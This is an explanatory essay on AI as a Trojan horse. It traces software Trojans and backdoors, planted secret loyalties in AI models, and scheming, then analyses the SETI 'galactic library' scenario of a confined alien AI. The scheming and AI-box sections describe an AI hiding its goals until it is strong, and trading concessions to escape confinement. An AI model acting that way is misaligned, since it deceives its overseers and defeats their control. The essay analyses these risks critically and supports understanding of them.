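# Powerful AI as a Trojan horse against those who accept it

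## What counts as a Trojan horse, and whose plan it hides

An AI Trojan horse is an AI system that people accept because it looks useful, but that also has a hidden function that works against them. The name comes from the legend in which the Greeks, after failing for ten years to take Troy, built a hollow wooden horse, hid soldiers inside it and pretended to sail home. The Trojans pulled the horse into their city as a trophy, and that night the soldiers opened the gates to the rest of the Greek army. By the early 1970s programmers were using the name for useful software with a concealed purpose, and people now have the same worry about AI. The purest case is a thought experiment in which a message from space offers humanity an AI. A more immediate worry is AI that people get from companies and rival states.

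People who call an AI a Trojan horse may suspect its maker, an intruder who tampered with it without the maker's knowledge, or the AI itself. A few use the term for malfunctions. Each suspicion calls for different evidence and precautions, so it helps to define the term carefully before asking how real the danger is.

### The parts of a Trojan horse

The legend and its software version have the same five parts. The *sender* makes or supplies the system. The *recipient* accepts it and either runs it or acts on its output. The *bait* is the promised benefit that leads the recipient to accept the system. The *payload* is the concealed harmful function, and the *trigger* is the condition under which the payload acts.

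A floppy disk from December 1989 had all five. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus* reported Scotland Yard's estimate that at least 10,000 copies of an "AIDS Information Diskette" had gone out to people in England, Scandinavia, Africa and the United States. The sender used the name PC Cyborg Corporation. The recipients included AIDS researchers and hospitals, and the bait was a program presented as a way to calculate the user's risk of infection. Once installed, the software counted how often the computer started up, and the ninetieth start was the trigger. The payload then hid the directories on the hard disk, scrambled the file names and demanded money.

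In a Trojan horse attack, the recipient gives the attacker's program the access it needs. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, define a Trojan horse as a program that masquerades as a useful service but exploits rights that its user has and its author lacks. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, gave the classic illustration, in which an attacker offers the operators of a computer a program so useful that they run it even though they did not produce it. Anderson thought a text editor would be ideal. An editor has to open its user's files to edit them, so a malicious one can copy those files or record passwords without breaking in. Similarly, an AI that a firm puts in charge of its accounts already has the access that a thief would want.

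A payload can work through what it tells the user, without access to the machine. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns, in *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, mention a Trojan horse that did no direct damage. It told users that the computer had a serious hardware fault and should be switched off, and those who obeyed lost their unsaved work. An AI that only gives advice could cause harm in the same way, with much more convincing advice, so the definition includes recipients who only act on a system's output.

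A footnote in Anderson's report credits D. J. Edwards with identifying the attack. This was Daniel Edwards of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, who also signed the study panel's covering letter to the Air Force. Edwards discussed these attacks four decades later in *Oral history interview with Daniel J. Edwards* (2013), and the archive's summary of the interview says that he introduced the term to computer security. But the phrase was in use before the report came out. The Unix manual dated 3 November 1971, which a post in TUHS's *History of chown semantics* reproduces, forbids giving away a program that runs with its owner's rights, because users "could create Trojan Horses" with it. A user who made a stranger the owner of such a program would have a program that wielded the stranger's rights. The manual doesn't explain the phrase, which suggests that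 its readers already knew it. Edwards may well have coined it, and the 1972 report was the first to credit him, but most programmers of the time probably learned it elsewhere.

### Viruses, worms, backdoors and logic bombs

The program on the AIDS disk was a Trojan horse, though newspapers called it a virus. CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer incident team, corrected them in a bulletin, explaining that the program, as a Trojan horse, had only a limited ability to spread. The number of machines it reached depended on how many disks somebody posted.

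A virus copies its code into other programs, which then do the same. The Vienna virus of the late 1980s spread this way, and it acquired many variants because one version of its code appeared in print. A worm also copies itself, but as a separate program that needs no host program, like the Internet worm that spread through Unix machines in 1988.

A backdoor (older writers say "trapdoor") is a concealed way to make a program do what the person who planted it wants, and it stays inactive until it receives a particular input. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a cash machine whose program should pay out only if the number on the card matches the number the customer types. A dishonest programmer adds a few characters to the line of code that makes this check, so that typing 9999 also works for any card. Ordinary customers won't notice the change.

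A logic bomb is code that sits idle until a particular time or event. In one American case, the software developer Davis Lu planted one on his employer's network, and his own dismissal set it off. According to SecurityWeek, it locked every user out as soon as the company disabled his account. He had named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", after his initials and the company's directory of accounts. Lu was sentenced to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*.

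These terms overlap because they describe different properties, and one program can have all of them. "Virus" and "worm" describe how a program spreads, "logic bomb" when it acts, "backdoor" who can control it, and "Trojan horse" how it gets in. In Anderson's account, the Trojan horse is the vehicle and a backdoor is its cargo. Landwehr and colleagues concede that almost any malicious code counts as a Trojan horse, since its author has to disguise it to get innocent users to run it.

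Landwehr and colleagues list Trojan horses and viruses among the flaws of computer systems. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats the objection that if a system has a virus, the flaw is the defect in the system, not the virus. A Trojan horse, however, gets in because somebody permits it, so it is hard to identify a defect. Landwehr and colleagues had noticed this, and answered that whether giving users that permission is a flaw depends on the setting. A system that let air traffic controllers install their own programs would be flawed, while a home computer that stopped its owner from doing so would be absurd. Most uses of AI fall between the two, and nobody has settled how much permission users should have in those cases.

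### Four ways for a helpful AI to turn out harmful

A *model*, the core of a modern AI system, is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine what the function does. *Training* is the automated process that sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's email, to carry out a task over many steps.

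Any hidden purpose in the dishonest text editor of Anderson's example would have been its programmer's. But nobody writes an AI model's weights by hand. Its makers choose the data and the scoring, and training sets the weights, so the model may do things that its makers never intended and cannot find by reading the weights. There are therefore more possible answers to the question of whose plan a harmful AI is carrying out.

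The hidden plan may belong to the sender. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe AI with a *secret loyalty*, which is a deliberately instilled, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. They compare such a system to a spy. They think foreign governments might plant one, but they worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation without any other person knowing.

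The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* is the most careful comparison of planted and unplanted goals, and it gives three reasons to be fairly hopeful that others can detect the planted kind. Somebody who plants a goal has to interfere with the training process, which leaves traces in logs, data and records of changes. The candidates for the model's loyalty are also few enough to list, so an auditor can test the model against each name. Finally, a loyal model needs some way to recognise its master, perhaps a password or a habit of phrasing, which an auditor can try to fake.

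The first of these advantages assumes that the defender has the records. If the sender is the culprit, the sender holds the logs and the data, and the recipient gets only a finished model or its answers. The sender can also run the known audits in private and adjust the model until it passes. The recipient then has to rely on tests of the model itself, whistle-blowers, and penalties that might deter the sender. If the sender is many light years away, the recipient can rely only on the tests.

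A Trojan horse is easier to detect when the sender is honest and a third party has tampered with the system. A lab employee might slip examples into the training data, or a hacker might alter the weights on their way to the customer. Anderson described the second method in 1972 as "clandestine code change", in which the attacker sends the operators a rigged update that looks legitimate, or intercepts a real one and rigs it. Only the intruder knows of the plan. The sender is as much a victim as the recipient and has every reason to be open, so logs and change records are valuable evidence here. Thimbleby and colleagues point out that before anyone can call one of two programs a Trojan horse, somebody has to show that the two are different. An honest sender may have a clean copy to compare, which a dishonest sender would never have made.

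The line between these two cases depends on who counts as the sender. If an engineer plants a secret loyalty in a company's model, the company is a victim of tampering, but if the founder does it, most people would say that the company did it. The customer faces the same risk either way, but the company is more likely to cooperate with an inquiry if the engineer was responsible.

A third possibility is that the plan belongs to the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the *treacherous turn*. Suppose an AI has ended up with goals its makers would reject, and is clever enough to understand its own situation. While it is weak, revealing those goals would get it corrected or shut down, so its best way to reach them later is to behave well for now. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it acts on them. A sincerely friendly AI would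 behave just as well in the meantime, so people cannot tell the two apart by a long record of good behavior.

The usual word for this is now *scheming*, which means that an AI hides goals of its own that nobody planted while it appears to cooperate. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* reproduces the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's list of five motives that could lead to scheming. The AI might have an alien goal, such as an attachment to an odd pattern in text. It might have a drive for power or survival that was useful during training and became an end in itself, much as some people come to want money for its own sake. It might want reward over the long run. It might have a distorted version of a human concept like honesty, know that it is distorted, and not want anyone to correct it. In the fifth case, the AI faithfully follows its official principles,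 which recommend scheming in the situation at hand, so nothing has gone wrong with its values.

In terms of the five parts, the trigger is the AI's own judgement that it can get away with its plan, and the sender is also a recipient, because the developer who ships the model is deceived along with the customer. Only the AI knows of the plan, if "know" is the right word. Landwehr and colleagues said that they did not wish to attribute intentions to programs, and that "malicious code" was shorthand for code from malicious people. That shorthand does not fit scheming, because there are no such people. Anyone who thinks that a model cannot have goals in the relevant sense will think that scheming never occurs, and that only the other three cases remain.

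Evidence of scheming is hard to find because there was no break-in for the logs to record. Securing the training process against intruders would not have helped either. Investigators can look for behaviour that changes when the AI seems to think it is unobserved, read the reasoning it writes down, or study the weights directly. A capable schemer would have a motive to undermine at least the first two methods.

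Who benefits from a trained model's behaviour is weak evidence of who, if anyone, planned it. The essay on secret loyalties points out that a model could become loyal to its maker by accident. Loyalty to one's creator is a simple idea and a common one in the stories that models learn from. This may be partly why Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering a question. When a model favours its maker's boss, investigators have good reason to examine the model more closely, but weaker grounds for accusing the boss.

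To plant a loyalty, a sender has to give a model one specific, lasting goal. Honest developers face a version of the same problem when they try to make a model safe. The harder that problem is, the fewer senders will succeed and the more unplanned goals there will be. A sender can even lose to a scheming model. Davidson and colleagues sketch a coup whose leaders rely on AI systems that only seem loyal and that later take power for themselves. This risk might deter a rational sender, but according to the essay it probably wouldn't deter many, because some people would accept a 90% chance of an AI takeover in return for a 10% chance of commanding a superintelligence.

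Finally, there may be no plan. A medical model might recommend a dangerous dose for a rare combination of drugs because its training data contained an error. Nobody knows about the problem until somebody gets hurt or a tester happens to find it, but nothing in the system is working to hide it, so ordinary methods have a fair chance of catching it. Landwehr and colleagues expected code review and testing to be reasonably effective against accidental flaws and much less effective against planted ones. An accident can be recognized because it happens whether or not anyone is watching and the harm serves no one in particular.

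Neither mark is conclusive. Accidental flaws survive longest in the parts of a program that people seldom use, which makes them look dormant. A careful saboteur can make a planted flaw look like a mistake. An attacker can also find an accidental flaw later and plan to exploit it, which makes it as dangerous as a backdoor.

Landwehr and colleagues thought that in practice one could still tell deliberate flaws from accidental ones, because "inadvertently created Trojan horse programs are hardly likely!" This is surely right for software that people write line by line, since nobody writes a concealed, conditional scheme against the user by mistake. But a scheming AI would be a Trojan horse that no human meant to build, and whether training can produce one is among the main disagreements about AI risk.

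### Two hard cases

A Trojan horse requires concealment, so a free AI service that openly collects its users' data doesn't count as one. The service has a sender, a recipient and an obvious bait, and it benefits the sender while doing the recipient some harm. But users who know about the data collection and accept it have agreed to a bargain, even if it may be a bad one.

Concealment is best judged by what an ordinary recipient understands when accepting something, not by what the small print says. The AIDS disk, one of the best-known Trojan horses in history, came with a licence under which anyone "not prepared to pay all amounts due" was to leave the programs alone. John McAfee, who ran an antivirus company, quoted the licence in a message that Humanist's *Warning* (1989) passed on to an academic mailing list. If small print counted as disclosure, the disk's sender would have had a defence.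 A chatbot whose front page states that it learns from conversations is therefore not a Trojan horse. If it also passes certain users' conversations to a government, and mentions this only in a clause about "partners", it comes at least fairly close to being one.

Inspecting the code would not settle such a case. Thimbleby and colleagues observe that, on purely technical grounds, a programmer who legitimately replaces parts of a system looks much like one who does so maliciously. They argue that "damage" presupposes somebody's values and intentions. The damage a Trojan horse does has to be judged by the recipient's values, since practically every payload benefits the person who planted it.

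The other hard case is a gift from a sender who is sincere but wrong. For example, a government donates an AI system for running hospitals, fully believing in it, and the system does harm. If the harm comes from a mistake, it is an accident. If an intruder or the AI itself is responsible, the gift is a Trojan horse, and the giver has been fooled too. The sender's sincerity rules out only the first of the four cases, though it can seem to rule out more when one is talking to an honest donor.

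A sender with good intentions can still send a Trojan horse. Thimbleby and colleagues note that people who write destructive programs may believe their work to be benign. A sender might be convinced that people would be better off if a machine quietly steered their decisions, expect them to refuse if asked, and so build in the steering without telling them. This is a Trojan horse even though the sender wishes the recipients well, because the hidden function takes away something they wanted to keep and they had no chance to refuse it.

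## The alien library thought experiment

People can usually find out something about whoever supplies them with an AI by looking up a company's record, talking to its former staff or taking it to court. They could do none of this with a sender in another solar system, so the purest form of the Trojan horse argument comes from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI). SETI researchers look for radio signals and other signs of technology from elsewhere in the universe.

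In their 2018 paper *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned imagine a large message that opens with a greeting: "We are friends. The galactic library is attached." The library is an AI that will quickly learn the reader's language and answer questions. The message then gives instructions for running it.

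*Decontamination* means making a received message or program safe by inspecting or cleaning it before use. In the 2000s, the physicist Richard Carrigan argued that signals from space might need it and suggested studying them on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned reply that no procedure can make a complex message safe with certainty.

### Earlier versions of the story

The astronomer Fred Hoyle had most of the idea in 1961, a year after the first systematic search for alien radio signals. In *A for Andromeda*, a BBC serial he wrote with John Elliot, scientists pick up a signal containing the design for a computer and a program to run on it. The computer gives them instructions for making living cells and, later, a young woman named Andromeda. She designs missiles for the British government and an enzyme that heals injured cells. One of the scientists suspects early on that the machine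 is hostile, but the government wants the technology too much to listen, and he eventually smashes the computer with an axe.

Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) is more pessimistic about what recipients could learn. Scientists on a secret Pentagon project use part of a signal to make a strange substance. Two of them investigate whether it could be a weapon and decide that it couldn't. The project closes without the scientists finding out whether the senders were good or evil, or whether there had been a message at all.

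The roboticist Hans Moravec included a version in his non-fiction book *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, people download an AI from space. It promises its owner new opportunities, deceives and destroys its hosts, and uses their planet's resources to send copies of itself to other planets. Edge's *Interstellar Viruses* recounts a conversation with the physicist Edward Teller about a similar possibility. The narrator theorises that the most successful form of life would be digital, and that it would travel as a signal and settle wherever a civilisation had discovered the general-purpose computer.

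In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), human researchers find a superintelligence themselves rather than receiving it in a message. They wake it while exploring the abandoned data archive where it is stored, and it takes over their laboratory and then whole civilisations.

Most of these recipients are greedy, careless or out of their depth, and a reader may feel that sensible people would have done better. Hippke and Learned imagine very careful recipients and ask whether their care would be enough.

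### When reading a message means running it

Even a short message that people can read without a computer could do harm. Hippke and Learned give the example of a threat to make the sun explode tomorrow, which might cause panic whether or not it was true.

Pictures are nearly as simple. In 2017 the astronomer René Heller posted a practice message of 1,902,341 binary digits for the public to decode. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pictures, each 359 dots by 757, with the digits standing for black and white. Once somebody has worked this out, people can print the pictures and study them on paper, so any harm has to come from what the message means.

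Such harm needn't involve deceit. In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, Shostak (2018), an astronomer at the SETI Institute, imagines a physicist who has spent a career studying the structure of matter when aliens send physics that is a thousand years ahead. He worries that a society handed discoveries would lose much of its reason to make its own. That harm would be serious, but plain knowledge has no concealed function, so the gift isn't a Trojan horse unless some of the knowledge is a trap.

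Recipients would use computers to read longer messages. Hippke and Learned point out that even a formula from a mathematics paper is hard to read in the code its author typed, before a program turns it into symbols. One such code, the typesetting language TeX, is *Turing-complete*, which means that, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation a computer can. A document written in TeX is therefore also a program. Compression creates the same difficulty. A sender who wanted to save transmission time would compress the message and include the procedure for unpacking it. Unpacking might take billions of steps, too many to do by hand, so the recipients would be running the sender's code before they had read the message.

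This shows that the line between reading a message and running it is blurred, but not that every long message is dangerous. An unpacking procedure may be short enough for people to understand completely and write their own version. It is also doubtful that unfamiliar code could attack a human computer without help. It is a larger step from a message that a program displays to one that is itself a mind, or something like one. *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021) discusses messages that contain programs, and its introduction raises the possibility that one could be complex enough to produce a form of consciousness when run. Recipients couldn't get answers from such a program by printing it out.

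### Trading with a confined AI

In the galactic library scenario, Hippke and Learned allow the recipients almost every precaution. Only a small group within a government has the message, and the group builds a computer on the Moon to run it. Readers may add any safety devices they like, such as remote-controlled fusion bombs to end the experiment. Researchers call this arrangement an *AI box*, in which the AI runs on an isolated machine and communicates with a few people through a narrow channel.

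The difficulty is that somebody has to talk to the AI, since otherwise there would be no point in running it. Suppose it offers a cure for cancer and asks in return for 10% more computing capacity. Hippke and Learned think it would seem rational to agree. But the recipients would then be trading with the AI, and the trade "has no clear limit". The cure might be blueprints for microscopic machines that nobody understands, and the recipients would have to decide whether to build and release them into the world.

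Each bargain could look reasonable compared with the one before, yet together they could give the AI far more power than anyone would have agreed to at the start. A careful group could adopt rules in advance, such as never adding hardware or building anything it doesn't understand. Hippke and Learned accept that people could refuse particular offers, but doubt that the staff would keep refusing, because they have sick relatives and consciences like anyone else. Some might come to believe that the AI was suffering and that keeping it locked up was wrong.

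Pressure would also come from outside. The secret could leak, and a public that heard of a cure for cancer on the Moon might demand it. Religious or philosophical movements might campaign for the AI's release, and a democratic government might not be able to hold out against a majority of its citizens.

A stronger box would not make the blueprints safe. If the recipients build a machine from the AI's design, a payload can reach them while the AI stays in its box. Thimbleby and colleagues describe a bogus hardware warning that worked this way, by getting users to do the damage themselves. The library affects the world outside its box as soon as people act on one of its answers, and the recipients can prevent this only by giving up much of what they wanted from it.

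### The argument in five premises

Hippke and Learned do not set out their argument formally. Turchin, who calls such a gift a "Trojan horse", develops some parts of it further. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The recipients get the benefit only by running the gift.
2. The sender may be hostile.
3. Somebody will run the gift.
4. Inspection cannot exclude a payload.
5. Confinement fails in the end.

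The conclusion is that once such a message arrives, humanity faces a risk of catastrophe that no precaution can reduce to zero. The fourth and fifth premises rule out the two obvious ways of benefiting from the library safely, checking it first and locking it up. The third rules out avoiding the danger by refusing the library.

The first premise is true of the library almost by definition, but a sender could put other things in the same message. Hippke and Learned advise humanity never to transmit code, and to send a plain-text encyclopedia, images and music in simple formats, so that nobody needs an advanced computer to read them. A considerate alien might reason the same way. If so, a message that offers its knowledge only through a program is slightly more suspicious than one that also includes a book. This is weak evidence, because a generous sender might choose an AI that can answer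 questions simply because it would be much more useful than a book.

The benefit could also come later. Turchin suggests that the best protection would be to put off SETI until humanity has built its own powerful AI, which could screen whatever arrived. He is not confident about this either, because an alien program developed over millions of years might defeat the screening.

The second premise requires only a possibility, so people with very different views of aliens can accept it. The two authors differ. In Universe Today's *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it*, Learned sees "no compelling reason at all to assume benevolence", while Hippke thinks it overwhelmingly likely that a message would be positive.

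On the third premise, Hippke and Learned observe that nobody could contain a repeating signal that amateurs could pick up. Turchin expects that most people would understand the danger, but that "someone will be willing to risk it". This is plausible for a public message, but in the story of the box on the Moon, a single careful group controls the only copy. If many people have the message, some of them will probably run it without a box, so the quality of boxes makes little difference. A single group can decline to run the message, and if it runs it anyway, the danger depends on whether its box holds. The third and fifth premises therefore apply largely to different situations, and anyone who uses both in an argument should specify which situation they mean.

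The fourth premise depends on how much assurance the recipients want. Hippke and Learned claim only that the recipients cannot have certainty, which is a very high standard, and people run software every day without it.

### Does confinement have to fail?

Hippke and Learned support the fifth premise by claiming that if the chance of escape in any single period is not zero, the AI "will be free at some point of time".

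This is correct if the chance stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 1% a year. The AI has a 99% chance of remaining confined through the first year and a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of remaining confined through the first two. The chance that it is still confined after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that it has escaped is about 63%. After five centuries, the chance that it has escaped is above 99%.

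But the yearly chance of escape might fall over time. Suppose it starts at 1% and halves every year. It never reaches zero, so it meets Hippke and Learned's condition. Yet the chance that the AI ever escapes cannot be greater than the sum of the yearly chances, and 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never exceeds 2%. The AI therefore has at least a 98% chance of staying in its box for ever.

Unless escape is certain in some single year, eventual escape is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Even then, the recipients can be fairly safe for any period they care about. If the chance is 1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, so the AI will eventually escape. But it would take more than 10²⁹ years for the chance of escape to reach 50%.

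| Chance of escape in each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that … | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 1%, then halving every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% every year, experiment ended after ten years | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

The risk could rise or fall over time. The operators would find and repair faults, which should make the box safer. But the AI would learn about its operators, who might grow careless after several quiet years. If they had traded computing capacity for cures, they would also be guarding a more capable AI than they started with. Hippke and Learned's point about trade therefore supports the fifth premise better than their point about probability does, because it gives a reason the risk might not fall.

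A figure like 1% can also reflect uncertainty about the box. Engineers might think there is a 99% chance that the design is sound, in which case the AI can never get out, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw the AI will find within a year. The total risk is then 1%, however long the experiment runs, and a first year without an escape is evidence that the design is sound. That evidence is weak if the AI might be waiting for a better opportunity, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

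The recipients can also end the experiment. Hippke and Learned provide bombs for this, but then reason as though the experiment would go on forever. At a constant 1% a year, an experiment that ends after ten years carries a total risk of under 10%, and one that ends after a single year carries 1%. The recipients could ask a prepared list of questions and then destroy the machine. Hippke and Learned also expect that any dictatorship holding the AI would eventually fall and that the AI would go free as a result, but the new government might choose to destroy it, or the dictatorship might already have done so.

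Stopping is hard because the recipients would have to give up something that might be curing diseases. It might also achieve little if other people had the message. If a hundred groups each ran the library for one year, with an independent 1% chance of escape each time, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%, the same as if one group ran it for a century. Near-certain escape is most plausible when people keep running the library in many places, which is the third premise.

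The fifth premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that nobody can guarantee that a box will hold, and that the danger grows with the length of the experiment, the number of experiments and the concessions people make to the AI. This version is enough to support the claim in the paper's title, but not the claim that the AI is bound to get out. The authors also call even well-designed boxes "useless", which is too harsh for something that might hold for as long as people needed it to.

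An escape would not necessarily be a catastrophe either, since the library may be genuine. If the AI had a 63% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of being hostile, and hostile and friendly AIs were equally likely to escape, the chance of a hostile AI getting loose would be about 0.6%. A hostile AI would presumably try harder to escape, but even if it always succeeded, the chance would rise only to 1%.

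### The authors' advice

Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives. They call the risk "very small (but not zero)" and think humanity could gain a great deal.

Several reports gave a different impression. Cosmos' *Don’t open ET communications, researchers say* opened by saying that the only sensible response would be to junk an encrypted message unread and wipe any hard drive it had touched. Only its final paragraph gave the authors' actual advice, to open messages, which it called a "remarkable volte-face". The Independent's *Messages received from aliens could ruin life on Earth, scientists warn* also began by saying that discarding messages unread would be safest, and left the recommendation to open them until near the end. Universe Today omitted the recommendation and closed with a joke about hitting delete. Vice's *Researchers Warn of Extraterrestrial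 Hacks* reported it correctly in the second paragraph.

The confusion comes partly from the paper's summary, which ends by stating that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". A hurried reader could easily miss the last five words. Academic work has repeated the warning too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the sentence in a passage on SETI without adding that the people who wrote it favour reading such messages.

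Hippke and Learned's conclusion is consistent with their argument, although Cosmos implied otherwise. Nobody can make the message perfectly safe, so anyone who will accept no risk of extinction has to destroy it. Hippke and Learned would read it because they accept a small risk for a large enough benefit. The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's summary on his blog in *Malware from Space* (2018), and commented only that people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. A reader called Sid more usefully pointed out in the comments that the paper never explains how it balances a tiny chance of a terrible outcome against the benefits.

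In comments to Universe Today, Hippke asked whether people would accept a 1% risk of dying if the other 99% brought a cure for every disease. Many people might accept that for themselves, particularly if they were ill. For humanity, the 1% would be a chance that everyone dies together. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths, while roughly 60 million people already die every year, most of them from disease. The offer looks good if only people now alive count, but much worse if the loss of all later generations counts as well. Two people who agreed about every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to accept.

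Turchin is more worried than Hippke and Learned and wants a rule against running any program received from space, but he too describes a case in which accepting would make sense. If 99% of civilisations at our stage destroy themselves, and an alien AI is equally likely to kill us or save us, running it would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. For a civilisation that already had a 90% chance of surviving by itself, running the same AI would lower that chance to 50%. A recipient would therefore have to estimate its own prospects as well as the sender's intentions, and it might be badly wrong about both.

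## Why a gift could succeed where a computer virus would fail

A signal from space can only supply a computer with data. For the signal to do technical harm, some machine on Earth has to treat part of that data as instructions. This might happen by accident, if the receiving software has a fault, or on purpose, if people choose to run what they have received. The early debate about dangerous signals was mostly about accidents, and the sceptics won it. Their arguments are much weaker against a message that people choose to run.

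### Carrigan's warning

Carrigan, the physicist who argued for decontamination, worried about home computers. Since 1999 the SETI@home project had been sending data from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to millions of volunteers, whose machines searched it for artificial signals. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), Carrigan warned that such signals might contain harmful information. He acknowledged the objection that computers on Earth have such peculiar logic and code that no outsider could infect them, and he suggested ways to test it.

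His follow-up paper, which Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) summarises, emphasised size more. A sender could easily transmit large amounts of information, and a message might well be too big for anyone to see what it was for. In *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 news story, Carrigan said that people could handle a beacon repeating less than a hundred kilobytes without many precautions. He also expected a larger message to include some lure to enlist a host's help. This was already the idea of a Trojan horse, but his critics concentrated on the virus.

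Seth Shostak replied that radio searches would destroy a virus before it reached any software. They average the incoming signal over seconds or even minutes, and SC Media's *ET could hack internet* quotes him comparing this to a "microbe filter". If a signal carried 100,000 binary digits a second, a receiver that averaged over one second would replace all of them with a single measurement of strength. Shostak conceded that searches for laser flashes have less of this protection, since they could record a long series of ones and zeroes. Averaging also helps only during the search, because astronomers who had found an artificial signal would want to record every detail of it.

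### What a blind attacker would have to guess

The most thorough reply came from Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert. According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), he had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. His *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* makes assumptions generous to the aliens, then estimates their chances of causing a *buffer overflow*, a fault that hackers often exploit.

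A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. Suppose a program sets aside 1,024 bytes but never checks how many arrive. Any extra bytes overflow into the neighbouring memory. That memory often holds a *return address*, which is the location of the next instruction the computer will run when it finishes the current part of the program. An attacker who replaces this address with the location of the buffer can make the computer run whatever code the attacker has put there.

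Hackers on Earth manage this by studying the program beforehand, or by probing a machine and watching how it responds. A sender many light years away can do neither, so it has to guess how far the return address lies from the buffer. That distance depends on the program, the processor and the software that translated the program into machine code, and Leech allows 10⁸ possible layouts. The sender also has to guess which address to write, for which he allows about 10⁹ possibilities. The chance of getting both right in one attempt is therefore 1 in 10¹⁷.

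Leech assumes, as Carrigan does, a link that carries about 10,000 bytes a second. If each attempt takes 256 bytes, the shortest length he considers, sending all 10¹⁷ combinations would take roughly 80 million years. At 4,096 bytes, the longest, it would take about 1.3 billion years.

A clever attacker could improve on this by writing the same return address many times in a row, so that one copy lands in the right place under many different layouts. If this trick removed all uncertainty about the layout, the sender would have only 10⁹ addresses to try, and sending 256 bytes for each would take about ten months. So the overflow calculation is not enough to rule out a virus. Leech's stronger argument is that the sender also has to fill the buffer with a program that the computer can run.

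Every type of processor has its own *instruction set*, the code its programs must be written in, and the sender has never seen ours. Leech estimates that a program to wipe a disk would need about 400 bytes. Each byte can take 256 values, so there are 256⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁶³, strings of that length. Leech prints 10⁹⁸⁰, and for an 800-byte program that spreads before it destroys, he gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ instead of about 10¹⁹²⁷. These errors don't affect his conclusion. He guesses that 10⁸ of the 400-byte strings would be lethal, so the chance of hitting one is about 1 in 10⁹⁵⁵ with the corrected count, or 1 in 10⁹⁷² with his.

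His guess of 10⁸ is probably a bigger mistake. If somebody could write a destructive program in 50 bytes, every 400-byte string that began with it would work too, and there are about 10⁸⁴³ of those. The chance of success would then be 1 in 256⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹²⁰, which is far better than Leech's figure but still hopeless. Leech also points out that for a virus to spread, the sender would have to guess how our networks work, and most of them came to use the same rules only through a series of historical accidents.

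A civilisation 50 light years away that learned about our computers from our broadcasts would be aiming its attack at machines a century out of date, because the broadcasts would take 50 years to reach it and the attack would take another 50 to reach us. In Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, the SETI researcher Andrew Siemion accepted that a sender with very deep knowledge of his group's systems might cause an overflow, but said it would do better to attack the world's satellite dishes and mobile phones, which are far more numerous.

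Security experts usually think poorly of "security through obscurity", a defence that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. Leech does too, but admits that obscurity is what protects us here. It would no longer protect us if the people who understood our computers helped the attacker.

### Recipients who do the translating

A reader's comment under the Centauri Dreams article points out that a virus has to exploit a particular weakness in a particular kind of computer, so if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. A Trojan horse, the commenter argues, could describe a computer of the sender's own design and a program for it, and people would build the computer and run the program. Turchin similarly argues against Carrigan that a direct infection seems implausible but human help would be easy to get.

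Turchin expects a message of this kind to have five parts:

- The *beacon* attracts attention. It might be a star that the senders have surrounded with structures, so that it dims in a way no natural star would. Astronomers who studied it would then notice a weaker transmitter nearby that carried the message.
- The *primer* teaches the recipients enough of the sender's language to follow the rest.
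- The *bait* might be an offer of help.
- The *blueprint* describes a simple computer.
- The *program* runs on that computer, and it contains the payload.

Only the program is strictly necessary, because the other parts exist to get people to run it. Turchin suggests starting the primer with pictures, which a sender can transmit line by line as early television did. Anyone who receives a radio signal must know something about radio equipment, so the pictures could show electronic components next to their symbols. The sender could then use those symbols to draw the circuits of a computer.

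None of this requires the sender to know anything about our machines, because the recipients choose the hardware, find room in its memory and convert the alien instructions into ones their own processors can run. Leech's attacker failed because it had to guess these details, which the recipients' engineers can work out from the manuals.

### Teaching a language from nothing

People have already sent a program into space without this kind of preparation. Engadget's *Hitting the Books* (2019) describes a chatbot called Ella, which went out with no primer for Visual Basic .NET, the programming language it was written in. Any aliens who received it probably couldn't run it.

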